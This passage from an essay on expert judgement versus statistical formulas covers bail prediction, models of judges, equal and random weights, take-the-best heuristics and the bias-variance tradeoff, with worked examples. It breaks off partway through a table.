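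Diagnosis looks much the same. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, found 46 comparisons between doctors and diagnostic rules, covering 13 conditions. In 36 of them, doctors and rules missed a similar share of sick patients, although the rules gave fewer false alarms in nine of those. The rules missed fewer sick patients in two comparisons and more in eight. No rule both missed fewer sick patients and gave fewer false alarms than doctors. Sanders and colleagues think most differences came from where doctors and rules set the threshold for calling someone ill, as happened with Burgess's cut-off. A lower threshold means fewer missed cases but more false alarms, and the best threshold depends on how bad each mistake is.

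### Judges and bail

Judges make the kind of prediction Meehl wrote about every time they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. New York law required them to consider whether the defendant would return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on several hundred thousand New York City cases and tested it on cases they had held back. The model used the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record.

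Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court if released. Judges may jail some people for good reasons that are not in the file, such as how they behave in the courtroom. Released defendants would then be lower risk than jailed ones with identical files, and a model trained only on released defendants would underestimate the risk of the jailed ones.

Kleinberg and colleagues got around this by using differences between judges. Which judge a defendant sees depends largely on who is on duty, so strict and lenient judges get similar cases. Suppose lenient judges release 90 defendants in every 100 and strict judges release 80. The researchers know what all 90 did. They can have the model pick out the ten riskiest, count those ten as jailed, and compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judges released, using only outcomes that actually happened. The model's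 choice of whom else to jail prevented more missed court dates than the strict judges' choice.

This works only for decisions stricter than those of the lenient judges. To estimate what would happen if the model made all the decisions, the researchers assumed that jailed defendants would have missed court as often as released defendants with similar files. On that assumption, the model could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more missed court dates. These results are simulated, and the true gains could be smaller if judges see things that the files leave out. Judges also released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and 56% of those they released failed to appear, a finding that doesn't depend on the assumption.

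Besides whether defendants appear in court, judges may care about violent crime or racial disparities in who goes to jail. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the model could improve on the judges while also reducing both.

### Why formulas do well

Part of the explanation is that an expert who reads the same file twice may reach two different conclusions. Suppose an expert weighs the evidence soundly but with some random variation, and two rounds of judgements on the same files correlate .64. The random variation then multiplies the correlation between the judgements and the outcomes by the square root of .64, which is .8, so a correlation that would have been .50 falls to .40. A formula avoids this loss because it always gives the same answer for the same file.

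People also weigh the evidence badly. In one study that Meehl reviewed, skilled readers of social-work records rated several factors from a client's first interview. A crude index of their ratings correlated .62 with the client's later progress, and .52 in a new group of 47 cases. When the same readers predicted directly which clients would make progress, they did no better than chance and did not agree with one another. A regression sets its weights from the outcomes of earlier cases, though weighting every cue equally often works nearly as well.

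Recht thinks formulas were almost bound to win because of how Meehl set up the contest. In Burgess's table, 85 men had five or six points, and 57 of them broke parole. The score alone gives no reason to treat any of these men differently from the others. Predicting that all of them will break parole would be right 57 times. A psychiatrist who knows only the score and picks 57 of the men by feel as likely violators would be right about 47 times on average.

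The general argument takes the same steps. Put everyone with identical information into one group, and let *q* be the share of the group for whom the outcome happens. A method that uses only this information has to make the same prediction, *p*, for the whole group. Its average score then depends only on *p*, *q* and the scoring rule, so the best *p* depends only on *q* and the scoring rule. One common rule, the Brier score, gives a penalty equal to the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average penalty for the group is

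*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. For the 85 men, saying 67% for each gives an average penalty of 0.22, and saying 90% gives 0.27. The best prediction is simply the past rate, provided that the future resembles the past. Recht calls this *metrical determinism*, by which he means that choosing the measure already decides which method is best.

The argument correctly shows that the best possible use of a given set of information is a statistical rule, but it doesn't show that anyone has found that rule. Twenty-one yes-or-no factors can combine in more than two million ways, so almost none of the combinations appear among even 3,000 parolees, and Burgess's adding of points was one guess at how to make predictions for the rest. An expert could come closer to the best rule than the formula in use does. Statistical prediction did worse than clinical judgement in 35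 of the 124 medical comparisons, although Recht writes that it is never worse. He also notes that doctors may use the same risk score for decades although it stops working well within years, which may be one reason why they can match their models. Another is that a doctor at the bedside often has information that the model lacks.

### Unique cases and broken legs

Many clinicians objected that averages are irrelevant to the person in front of them. The psychologist Gordon Allport wrote in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that this delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so, because he will either reoffend or not. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill replied to arguments like this in 1952 that if every patient were unique, a doctor's memory of earlier patients would be useless too. Grove and Meehl give the example of a prisoner who is forced to play Russian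 roulette once and can choose between a revolver with one bullet in six chambers and a revolver with five. He will either live or die, but nobody would tell him that the choice doesn't matter. That seems to me decisive against Allport's conclusion, though it leaves open which group of past cases a person belongs to.

Meehl illustrated what a formula can miss with a Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. This Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this will put his chance of going near zero, but a table of past Fridays doesn't include the injury. Meehl accepted that clinicians can notice such things, and proposed counting how often they are right when they say a case is different. If they do worse than the table on those cases too, he argued, we should ignore them, and so "always the actuary will have the final word". This is a good test, but it requires someone to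 record the exceptions, and whether experts should be free to overrule a formula depends on what those records show.

Robert Holt, a clinical psychologist at New York University, argued from 1958 onwards that comparisons between experts and formulas were unfair. Making a prediction involves deciding what matters for the outcome, choosing what information to gather, gathering it and finally combining it. Meehl had compared experts with formulas only on the last step, although formulas depend on people for the others. Holt also complained that researchers often asked clinicians to predict things outside their expertise, such as college grades, from information they had not chosen. The formula, by contrast, was based on earlier results for that same outcome. He thought clinicians who had first studied the outcome and the relevant statistics would do much better.

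Meehl agreed that people have to do most of the earlier steps, and that clinicians' impressions can be among the cues. In 1941, Phyllis Wittman used such impressions in a scale for predicting how schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock treatment. The scale combined 30 ratings, weighted by judgement, and some were as impressionistic as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. It put about 81% of 343 patients in the right one of five categories of improvement, while the psychiatric staff got about 45% right. The staff probably had an advantage, since they may have influenced the ratings of how well the treatment had worked.

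Holt's complaint that clinicians were unprepared is stronger, because few studies gave experts the sort of preparation he described. Sarbin's counsellors, however, were predicting grades at their own university, and most had doctorates and long experience of advising students. Kuncel's experts were often choosing people for jobs they knew well. Preparation may help, but neither group beat the formula.

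## Why do equal weights do almost as well as fitted ones?

Fitting weights to outcomes requires records of how earlier cases turned out. Without such records, one can take the weights from an expert instead. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, tried this with 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, knowing only their eleven scores on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire. The patients' actual diagnoses were either psychosis or neurosis, a milder disorder. For each psychologist, Goldberg ran a regression that predicted the psychologist's ratings from the eleven scores, without using the diagnoses. He then used the resulting weights, which roughly describe how that psychologist used the test, as a formula for judging the patients.

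The typical psychologist's ratings correlated .28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's correlated .31. Of the 29 models, 25 did better than the psychologist they copied. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, 72% still did better. Psychologists call replacing a judge with a model of that judge *bootstrapping*, which is unrelated to the statistical technique of the same name.

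### Why the copy does better

A psychologist's rating can be split into a weighted sum of the scores and a remainder. The remainder includes the effects of boredom, fatigue and distraction, which are unrelated to the patient. It may also include skill, if the psychologist notices combinations of scores that a weighted sum cannot express. A model that uses only the weighted sum drops the whole remainder, so it does better than the psychologist if the remainder contains more noise than skill.

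Goldberg measured this with an equation from earlier work on judgement:

judge's accuracy = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

Here *R*ₑ is how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnoses, and *G* is how closely the judge's weighted sum agrees with that best one. *R*ₛ is how closely the judge's ratings follow the judge's own weighted sum. *C* is the correlation between what the judge's weighted sum leaves unexplained in the ratings and what the best one leaves unexplained in the diagnoses. The model's accuracy is *G* × *R*ₑ, which for the typical psychologist was .68 × .46, or .31. The first term for the psychologist is that figure multiplied by *R*ₛ, which was .77, giving .24. *C* was only .08, so the second term adds less than .05. Clinicians believed that reading this test depended on spotting patterns, and they did have a little skill of that kind, but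 too little to make up for their inconsistency.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists also cancels much of the inconsistency. The averaged ratings correlated .35 with the diagnoses, and a model of them did slightly worse, at .33. Averaging did better than modelling a typical individual, though it requires every psychologist to read every profile.

Robert Libby reported an exception in 1976. He asked 43 loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. On average, they classified 74% of the firms correctly, compared with 72% for their models. But some of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions, and when Goldberg rescaled them, 72% of the models did better than the officers. Ranking the firms by their ratio of assets to liabilities alone gave the correct answer 80% of the time.

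### Weights drawn at random

Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, at first thought that such models worked because they extracted an expert's sound principles from the expert's inconsistent behaviour. He withdrew that explanation in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972). He had begun to wonder whether any linear model would work, and asked an assistant to program a computer to draw the weights at random, with only their signs fixed in advance so that every cue counted in the direction believed to be right. The computer made 10,000 such formulas for each set of data.

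Dawes and Bernard Corrigan published the results in 1974, after referees at another journal had turned the paper down. Dawes presented them again in 1979 in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. The table shows correlations with the outcome for four of the five data sets. The last column gives a regression's accuracy on cases not used to build it.

| Outcome predicted | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases |
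|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (29 clinicians) | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Illinois students' grades (80 Illinois students judging) | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| The same grades (41 Oregon students judging) | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Staff ratings of Oregon students (admissions committee) | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

Random weights did about as well as the experts' weights, or better. Goldberg's account of inconsistency still explains why a model does better than the person it copies, but the experts' weights seem to have contributed little beyond the right direction for each cue. Equal weights did better than random ones in every row. This was bound to happen, because the average of thousands of random formulas is in effect the equal-weight formula, and an average of imperfect predictions is more accurate than a typical one of them, since some of their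 errors cancel.

The four rows provide less evidence about experts than they appear to. The judges in the two middle rows were graduate students, and both groups predicted the grades of the same 90 people. The committee's .19 is based on 23 applicants. Dawes also considered whether the averages hide a few outstanding judges. Five of the 29 clinicians did better than equal weights, but none of the 80 Illinois students did.

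The comparison between formulas doesn't depend on how good the judges were. When predicting grades, the regression correlated .69 with the outcomes it was fitted to but only .57 with those of new cases. Equal weights stayed at .60 because they weren't fitted to any data. Regression was clearly better only for the psychiatric patients, where there were 861 cases for eleven cues instead of 90 for ten.

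### Why the exact weights matter so little

Most cues in these studies relate to the criterion in the same direction whatever the other cues are. For example, a higher test score makes success more likely for applicants with good or bad grades. A weighted sum approximates such relationships well even when the true rule is not a sum. In the fifth data set, an extreme case, Douwe Yntema and Warren Torgerson had people learn the values of ellipses that differed in size, shape and greyness. The experimenters computed each value by multiplying the three features in pairs and adding the products, so greater size never lowered the value, though the amount it added depended on the other two features. Adding the features gave predictions that correlated .97 with the true values, compared with .84 for people who had practised with feedback.

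Measurement error also favours simple sums. Suppose only students who are above a certain level in both ability and diligence pass a course. With perfect measurements, the boundary between passing and failing would have a sharp corner, which a weighted sum can't reproduce because its boundary is a straight line. But grades and tests measure ability and diligence with error, so a student who scores just below the required level on one and far above it on the other may well pass. The best boundary is then a curve, which gets closer to a straight line as the error grows.

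The third reason is that accuracy changes very slowly around the best weights, which Dawes called a *flat maximum*. The harm from an error in a weight is proportional to the square of the error, so moderate errors do little. For example, with one standardised cue whose correct weight is 0.71, predictions leave half the variation in the criterion unexplained. A weight that is wrong by 0.3 adds only 0.3², or 0.09, to the unexplained share.

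Suppose now that grades and test scores are standardised and uncorrelated, and that their correct weights for predicting first-year marks are 0.5 and 0.3. The ideal sum has a variance of 0.5² + 0.3² = 0.34, so its standard deviation is 0.583. The equally weighted sum, grades plus test, has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.414. The covariance of the two sums is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and dividing it by both standard deviations gives their correlation:

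0.8 / (0.583 × 1.414) = 0.97

The two formulas would therefore rank applicants almost identically, although one gives grades two-thirds more weight than the test. The ideally weighted sum correlates .58 with the marks, and the equally weighted sum .57. If school grades and test scores correlated .5, as they might, the two sums would correlate .99 with each other.

But the department has to estimate the ideal weights, and with twenty past students, an error of 0.2 in each weight is ordinary. If the regression gave weights of 0.7 and 0.1, the resulting sum would correlate only .92 with the ideal one, and the department would have done better to use equal weights.

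### What the proofs cover

Hogarth (2006) recounts in *On ignoring scientific evidence* what he and Hillel Einhorn showed mathematically in 1975. Equal weights lose no accuracy on new cases from having been fitted to old ones, and under some conditions they predict better than regression. Einhorn and Hogarth also calculated the lowest possible correlation between an equally weighted sum and the ideally weighted one. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, gives its square as (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*, for *k* cues that all correlate *r* with one another. The lowest correlation is .71 for two uncorrelated cues, .74 for ten cues that intercorrelate .5, and .32 for ten uncorrelated cues. These worst cases arise when only one of the cues matters.

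Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, calculated the average loss instead of the worst one. He assumed that the cues are uncorrelated and that the correct weights are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, and he replaced them all with 0.5. He concluded that the expected loss is less than *k*/96 of the variation in the criterion. The correct figure is *k*/48, because the average squared distance between 0.5 and a weight in that range is 1/48. With two cues, the expected loss is therefore about 4% instead of 2%.

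Wainer's conclusion still holds after the correction, but it depends on how large the weights are. He noted that equal weighting loses the same amount for any range of weights half a point wide. In his own range, each cue explains on average 13/48 of the variation and equal weighting loses 1/48, a thirteenth of that. If the weights lie between 0 and 0.5, each cue explains on average only 4/48, and the same loss is a quarter of that. Wainer's advice to drop cues with very small weights is therefore an important part of the method.

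### Where adding up goes wrong

The correlation between an equally weighted sum of standardized cues and the criterion is the sum of the cues' correlations with the criterion, divided by the standard deviation of the sum. Suppose four cues each correlate .3 with the criterion and .2 with one another. The variance of their sum is 4 + 12 × 0.2 = 6.4, so the sum correlates 1.2/2.53, or .47, with the criterion. Adding a fifth cue that correlates .2 with the others but does not correlate with the criterion reduces this to .40. Counting one of the original four in the wrong direction instead reduces it to .30, no better than a single cue.

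Goldberg's patients show how much the choice of cues can matter. Equal weights on all eleven scales gave a correlation of .34, but a formula that added three of the scales and subtracted two others reached .44, close to the regression's .46. Goldberg had derived this formula in earlier work on the same collection of profiles, so .44 may overstate its accuracy. Still, most of the regression's advantage over equal weights in the first row of the table seems to come from giving little weight to unhelpful scales.

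Einhorn and Hogarth recommended fitted weights when there are enough cases to show reliably that the weights differ, but Wainer thought that equal weights lose little even when the correct weights are known exactly. Both can be right if the person using equal weights has already removed the useless cues, which is easier with many cases. If one cue matters far more than another, more data will favour fitted weights. For two uncorrelated cues, the equally weighted sum correlates .89 with the correctly weighted sum when the correct weights are in the ratio three to one, and .83 when the ratio is five to one.

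Equal weights also fail when the direction of a cue depends on something else. Weight loss is a good sign in a patient being treated for obesity and a bad one in a patient with cancer, so neither a positive nor a negative weight is right for a group containing both. A plain regression would not solve this either. The formula needs a term that combines weight loss with diagnosis, or each group needs its own formula. A cue that is best in the middle of its range, such as body temperature, is easier to handle because one can use its distance from the normal value.

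McClelland's main objection is about choosing the best option from a shortlist. Nobody needs a formula to reject an applicant who is worse than another on every cue. After those applicants are removed, anyone with better grades than another applicant has worse test scores, so the cues are negatively correlated. Scores based on equal weights then agree much less well with scores based on the correct weights. In one of his examples, where two cues correlate −.93 and the correct weights are 0.75 and 0.25, the equally weighted sum accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the ideal one.

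The resulting choice is usually better than that figure suggests, because the options left on a shortlist are all fairly good. In the same example, equal weights pick an option worth 90% as much as the best one. In another example, equal weights applied to an automobile club's ratings of 24 cars picked a car worth 59 points on the club's own scale, while the best was worth 68. Weighting the eleven features by their rank in importance picked the best car.

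### What the expert still has to supply

Equal weighting still requires someone to choose the cues and to know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes and Corrigan concluded that the whole skill is choosing the right variables and then adding them up. The numbers must also be on comparable scales. Oregon's admissions rule multiplied grades by 100; otherwise, grades on a four-point scale would have had very little effect on a total that included test scores in the hundreds.

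Sometimes these choices take no special expertise. When a doctor asked Dawes whether he could predict how well the doctor and his wife got along, Dawes proposed subtracting a couple's rate of arguments from their rate of lovemaking. In existing records from 42 couples, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they made love, but only two of the 30 happy couples did. In another study, of 27 people at Oregon, the difference correlated .40 with their ratings of their own happiness, although neither rate alone correlated reliably with those ratings.

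Choosing the cues was harder when Denver's police wanted new ammunition in 1974. They wanted a bullet that would stop an attacker, civil-liberties groups feared worse injuries, and each side argued for or against particular bullets. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and asked ballistics experts to rate the bullets on those aims. The policymakers could not agree on how much each aim mattered, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the aims equally. They found a bullet that stopped attackers better than the existing one and was less likely to cause serious injury, and the city council accepted it.

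The correct weights here depended on what the city valued, so they could not have been estimated from past cases. McClelland calculated that if stopping an attacker deserved a weight of 0.7 and avoiding injury 0.3, equal weights would select a bullet worth only 65% of the best one. Equal weights gave Denver an acceptable compromise but could not determine how much an officer's safety should count against a suspect's life.

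## How can ignoring information improve a prediction?

Equal weighting drops the fitted weights but still uses every cue. In the 1990s, Gigerenzer's group tried rules that also leave out most of the cues. The usual task was to judge which of two things is higher on a criterion, such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants.

### Four rules

Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, start with the *recognition heuristic*. When asked which of two cities is larger, a person who has heard of only one picks that one and looks up nothing else. This helps only if people are more likely to have heard of larger cities. In a pilot study with 26 Chicago undergraduates, the recognised city was larger in about 80% of the pairs in which a student knew only one name. This percentage is called the *recognition validity*.

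If the person has heard of both cities, *take-the-best* continues as follows:

1. Look up the most valid cue not yet tried, for both cities.
2. If one city has a "yes" on that cue and the other does not, stop looking. Otherwise go back to step 1.
3. Choose the city with the "yes". If no cue separates the two, guess.

A cue's *validity* is the share of its decisions that are correct, counting only the pairs it can decide. For example, 15 of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants had a football team in the top division and 68 did not, so this cue decides 15 × 68 = 1,020 of the 3,403 possible pairs. The city with the team is larger in 87% of them, so the cue's validity is .87. Being the national capital has a validity of 1.00, because Berlin is the largest city, but it decides only the 82 pairs that include Berlin.

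*Tallying* means looking up every cue, in any order, counting the "yes" answers for each city and choosing the city with more. When all the answers are known, this gives the same choice as equal weighting, in which each "yes" adds a point and each "no" subtracts one. A city with *t* "yes" answers on *n* cues then scores *t* − (*n* − *t*) = 2*t* − *n*, which ranks cities exactly as *t* does.

A *fast-and-frugal tree* sorts one case into a category instead of comparing two cases. *Heuristics as conceptual lens for understanding and studying the usage of bibliometrics* (Bornmann and Marewski, 2019) describes a tree that Lee Green and David Mehr designed for patients with suspected heart trouble. If the electrocardiogram shows a change in a particular segment, the patient goes straight to the coronary care unit. If it doesn't, and chest pain is not the main complaint, the patient gets an ordinary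 bed. For the remaining patients, the doctor checks five further signs, and any one of them is enough for the coronary care unit. Because the doctor can stop after any question, the three questions lead to only four end points. If the doctor always had to ask all three, there would be eight.

### Mainz or Wuppertal?

Take-the-best and tallying can disagree about the same two cities. Gigerenzer and Goldstein's data for Mainz and Wuppertal are an example.

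| Cue, in order of validity | Validity | Mainz | Wuppertal |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | no | no |
| Once an exposition site | .91 | no | no |
| Top-division football team | .87 | no | no |
| On the Intercity rail line | .78 | yes | yes |
| State capital | .77 | yes | no |
| One-letter licence plate | .75 | no | yes |
| University | .71 | yes | yes |
| In the industrial belt | .56 | no | yes |
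| In former East Germany | .51 | no | no |

Someone using take-the-best finds no difference on the first four cues, sees that only Mainz is a state capital, and chooses Mainz. The licence plate and the industrial belt both favour Wuppertal, but the search stops at the first difference, so they cannot change the decision. Someone using tallying looks up all nine cues and chooses Wuppertal by four to three.

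Tallying is right here, since Wuppertal had about 384,000 inhabitants and Mainz about 179,000. Take-the-best wrongly chooses Mainz because it checks the state-capital cue (validity .77) just before the licence-plate cue (.75). In the reverse order, it would also have chosen Wuppertal. Across all pairs, however, the two rules are about equally accurate when a person knows every cue value.

### When it helps not to have heard of a city

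With the recognition heuristic, a person who recognises only some cities can be more accurate than one who recognises them all. Suppose there are 100 cities, the recognition validity is 0.8, and the *knowledge validity* is 0.6, meaning that when a person recognises both cities, their other knowledge gives the right answer 60% of the time.

A person who recognises all 100 cities can never use recognition and scores 60%. A person who recognises 50 faces three kinds of pair among the 4,950 possible ones:

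- In 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs, the person recognises exactly one city and is right 80% of the time.
- In 1,225 pairs, the person recognises both and is right 60% of the time.
- In 1,225 pairs, the person recognises neither, guesses, and is right 50% of the time.

The expected score is (2,500 × 0.8 + 1,225 × 0.6 + 1,225 × 0.5)/4,950, or about 68%. For any number *n* of recognised cities out of *N*, with recognition validity *α* and knowledge validity *β*, the same reasoning gives

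[*n*(*N* − *n*)*α* + ½*n*(*n* − 1)*β* + ¼(*N* − *n*)(*N* − *n* − 1)] / ½*N*(*N* − 1)

With these validities, the score is highest, at just over 68%, when the person recognises 60 cities.

Goldstein and Gigerenzer showed that such a less-is-more effect occurs only when the recognition validity is higher than the knowledge validity. Suppose the person who knows all 100 cities forgets one. That person now judges the 99 pairs that include this city by recognition, which is right 80% of the time, instead of by knowledge, which is right 60% of the time. The person judges the other pairs as before.

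A person who has not heard of a city can use that as a cue, because it is evidence that the city is small. The calculation assumes that recognition validity and knowledge validity stay fixed as the number of recognised cities changes. But people who learn the names of more cities usually learn something else about them too. If that raised the knowledge validity from 0.6 to 0.7, recognising all the cities would again be best.

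The effect also seems to be small when people make the judgements. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that American students judged the populations of German cities slightly better than those of American ones, and that the reverse was true of German students.

### The German cities

Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best with other methods by simulating 252,000 people. The simulated people recognised anywhere from none to all of the 83 cities, and knew anywhere from none to all of the facts about the ones they recognised. Each answered all 3,403 pairs with each method. Five of the rival methods were suggested by colleagues in statistics and economics, whom the researchers had asked for methods that would beat take-the-best. The sixth, the *Minimalist*, works like take-the-best but tries the cues in random order.

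| Method | Correct answers, on average | Facts looked up per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 65.8% | 5.9 |
| Tallying, weighted by validity | 65.8% | 20 |
| Regression | 65.7% | 20 |
| Tallying | 65.6% | 20 |
| Linear model, weighted by validity | 62.3% | 20 |
| Linear model, equal weights | 62.1% | 20 |
| Minimalist | 64.7% | 5.6 |

Each city has ten of the 20 facts, because the researchers counted recognition as a tenth cue. Take-the-best used fewer than a third of the facts and did as well as any other method.

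The two linear models did worse because, unlike tallying, they subtracted points for each "no"; their weights had little to do with it. Most cities have more "no" answers than "yes" answers, so a recognised city could score lower than an unrecognised one, which lost points only for being unknown. The gap disappeared when the two models used the recognition heuristic first.

This contest measured how well each method fit known data. Gigerenzer and Goldstein took the cue order from all 83 cities and fitted the regression to the true populations of all of them, so no method had to predict anything about new cities. The methods tied, although one took much less work, but this does not show that leaving out information improves prediction.

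### Twenty data sets

Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran that test in 1999 on 20 data sets, on subjects including homelessness in American cities, professors' salaries, house prices and how long different mammal species sleep. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) note in *Homo Heuristicus* that ten of the sets came from a regression textbook. Each method learned from half of the cases in a set and then judged pairs from the other half.

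| Method | Fitting | Prediction | Cues looked up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 75% | 71% | 2.4 |
| Tallying | 73% | 69% | 7.7 |
| Regression | 77% | 68% | 7.7 |
| Minimalist | 69% | 65% | 2.2 |

Regression was the most accurate on the cases it had learned from, but its accuracy fell by nine percentage points on new ones, while that of take-the-best fell by four. As with Dawes's student grades, the regression weights partly reflected chance patterns. Take-the-best needs only the order of the cues and the direction each one points.

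This result surprised people in the field. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall asking audiences at their talks how close take-the-best would come to regression. Experienced decision theorists expected it to do five to ten points worse, and nobody guessed it would do better.

In one of the data sets, the task was to judge which of two Chicago high schools had the higher drop-out rate. According to Collins, in *Gerd Gigerenzer's Gut Feelings*, regression got 72% right in fitting and 54% in prediction, while take-the-best got 65% and 60%. Guessing would get 50%, so even take-the-best predicted only ten points better than chance. Across all the data sets, its average lead was three points over regression and two over tallying.

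### Were the contests fair?

Czerlinski and her colleagues converted every numerical cue to a yes or no, depending on whether the value was above the median. This suits take-the-best, which moves to the next cue only when two cases tie. Exact numbers almost never tie, so with them take-the-best would nearly always use only the first cue. But the conversion removes information that regression could use about how far apart two values are.

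Peltola, Jokinen and Kaski (2019), in *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic*, compared several versions of take-the-best with logistic regression, a form of regression for yes-or-no outcomes, on four data sets. They split each set at random 1,000 times and varied how many cases the methods learned from. Their own version of take-the-best beat logistic regression on homelessness, professors' salaries and the German cities. On the fuel mileage of cars, the largest set, logistic regression was best at every training size except the smallest. Treating small differences as ties improved take-the-best considerably on the cars, but not enough to beat logistic regression. Because the car data had both numerical cues and plenty of cases, this result supports two of the objections but doesn't show which one explains it.

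Another objection is that take-the-best looks simple only because someone has already ordered the cues. Peter Juslin and Magnus Persson pointed out in 2002 that computing the cue validities for the German cities means checking nine cues on 3,403 pairs, or 30,627 comparisons. Todd and Gigerenzer similarly concede that decision trees are easy to use but can take a lot of computation to build.

The Minimalist tries the cues in random order. This lowered accuracy by about one point in the German contest, where people mostly had patchy knowledge. On the 20 data sets, it lowered predictive accuracy by six points, and the Minimalist did worse than regression. So a good order matters a great deal, and the objection is serious for anybody who claims that people work out validities in their heads. The objection matters less for an office that wants a rule to print on a form, because somebody has to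 order the cues only once. Regression also needs more calculation than ordering the cues does, since it has to allow for how the cues relate to one another.

The remaining criticism is that regression was a weak benchmark. Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003) point out in *Fast, frugal, and rational* that regression is a practical tool suited to problems where the effects of cues add up. Beating it is therefore not evidence against the laws of probability, although Gigerenzer and Goldstein had presented their contest as evidence that good inference need not follow classical norms. Chater and colleagues think that explaining why take-the-best works requires probability theory.

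They also ran a new contest on the German cities with four stronger methods:

- a small neural network
- C4.5, a standard program for building decision trees
- the nearest-neighbour method, which finds the most similar pair it has already seen and copies that answer
- a model from psychology that lets all the earlier pairs vote, with more similar ones counting for more

Each method learned from some portion of the 6,806 pairs of cities (counting each pair in both orders) and then judged all of them. Take-the-best did better than the other methods when they learned from few pairs and almost as well when they learned from many. Chater and colleagues concluded that the city problem hardly distinguishes between the methods and gives no strong reason to prefer take-the-best as an account of how people think. They also doubted that looking up fewer facts makes take-the-best faster, because a brain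 that retrieves many facts at once would save little time by stopping early.

Gigerenzer and Brighton replied that the test was flawed because the 6,806 pairs included the ones the methods had learned from, which rewarded memory. A method that memorised every pair it saw and guessed on the rest would score 90% after seeing 80% of the pairs, although it could predict nothing. When Brighton repeated the contest in 2006 and scored each method only on cases it had not seen, take-the-best beat all its rivals however much data they had to learn from. He usually found the same pattern across the 20 data sets. Gigerenzer and Brighton advocate take-the-best, but they are right about the test, and Meehl had also asked for cases to be held back in comparisons with experts.

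Brighton also tested a more careful way of ordering the cues. Ordinary take-the-best calculates each cue's validity from all the pairs of cities that differ on that cue, including pairs that earlier cues would already have settled. The careful version recalculates the validity of each remaining cue using only the undecided pairs. It fitted the known cities better, but on new cities it did worse than ordinary take-the-best and only about as well as the neural network and the tree programs.

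This is the clearest example of ignored information helping, because the two versions differ only in how they order the cues. After a few cues, only a handful of undecided pairs are left, so the recalculated validities depend heavily on which cities happened to be in the sample. The cruder order is less exact but varies less from sample to sample. However, the recalculated order predicted more accurately in one of the two artificial data sets that Gigerenzer and Brighton constructed to compare the versions.

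## Under what conditions do simple rules win?

Ordinary take-the-best uses a cue order that is less exact but varies less from sample to sample. Whether this makes its judgements more accurate depends on how much error the inexactness adds and how much the stability removes, and statisticians can calculate both.

### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose that students with Carla's grades and test score average 60 marks at the end of the first year. Three departments predict her mark with the same method, but each builds its formula from its own past students, and their predictions are 58, 64 and 70. The average prediction is 64, so the method is 4 marks too high for students like Carla. This error is the *bias*, and its square is 16. The predictions differ from their own average by −6, 0 and +6, and the mean of the squared differences, 24, is the *variance*. The squared bias and the variance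 add up to 40, which is also the mean squared distance of the three predictions from 60: (4 + 16 + 100)/3.

Carla's own mark will probably differ from 60 as well, because she may fall ill or get a generous examiner. The variance of such students' marks around 60 is the *noise*, and no method that uses only grades and test scores can remove it. So

average squared error = bias² + variance + noise

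This holds in general because every prediction error is the sum of noise, the method's average error and the scatter due to the sample. Squaring that sum gives the square of each part plus products of different parts, and those products average out to zero.

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, used this formula to explain the strengths and weaknesses of neural networks, which can learn almost any pattern and so tend to have little bias but high variance. Gigerenzer and Brighton applied it to human judgement. They argue that a rule that ignores information usually has more bias than a regression but can still predict better if its lower variance outweighs the added bias.

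### Break-even at fifty students

The department from the earlier example has two cues, grades and test scores, which are standardised and uncorrelated. Their correct weights are 0.5 and 0.3. Let the noise variance be 1, and let *n* be the number of past students.

A regression estimates both weights. Its estimates are right on average, so it has no bias, but each one varies between samples with a variance of about 1/*n*. An error in a weight adds its square to the prediction error, so the two weights together add about 2/*n* on average.

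A simpler model gives both cues the same weight, so it estimates only one number. The best shared weight is 0.4, which is 0.1 too low for grades and 0.1 too high for the test, so the squared bias is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The shared weight multiplies the sum of the two cues, which has a variance of 2, so the variance of its estimate is only 1/(2*n*). An error in the weight affects both cues, so it adds 2 × 1/(2*n*), or 1/*n*, to the expected squared error.

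The regression's average squared error is therefore 1 + 2/*n*, and the simpler model's is 1 + 0.02 + 1/*n*. They are equal when 1/*n* = 0.02, which gives *n* = 50. (Small samples make both variances slightly larger than these formulas, and the exact figure for normally distributed cues is 53.)

| Past students | Regression, two weights | One shared weight |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.100 | 1.070 |
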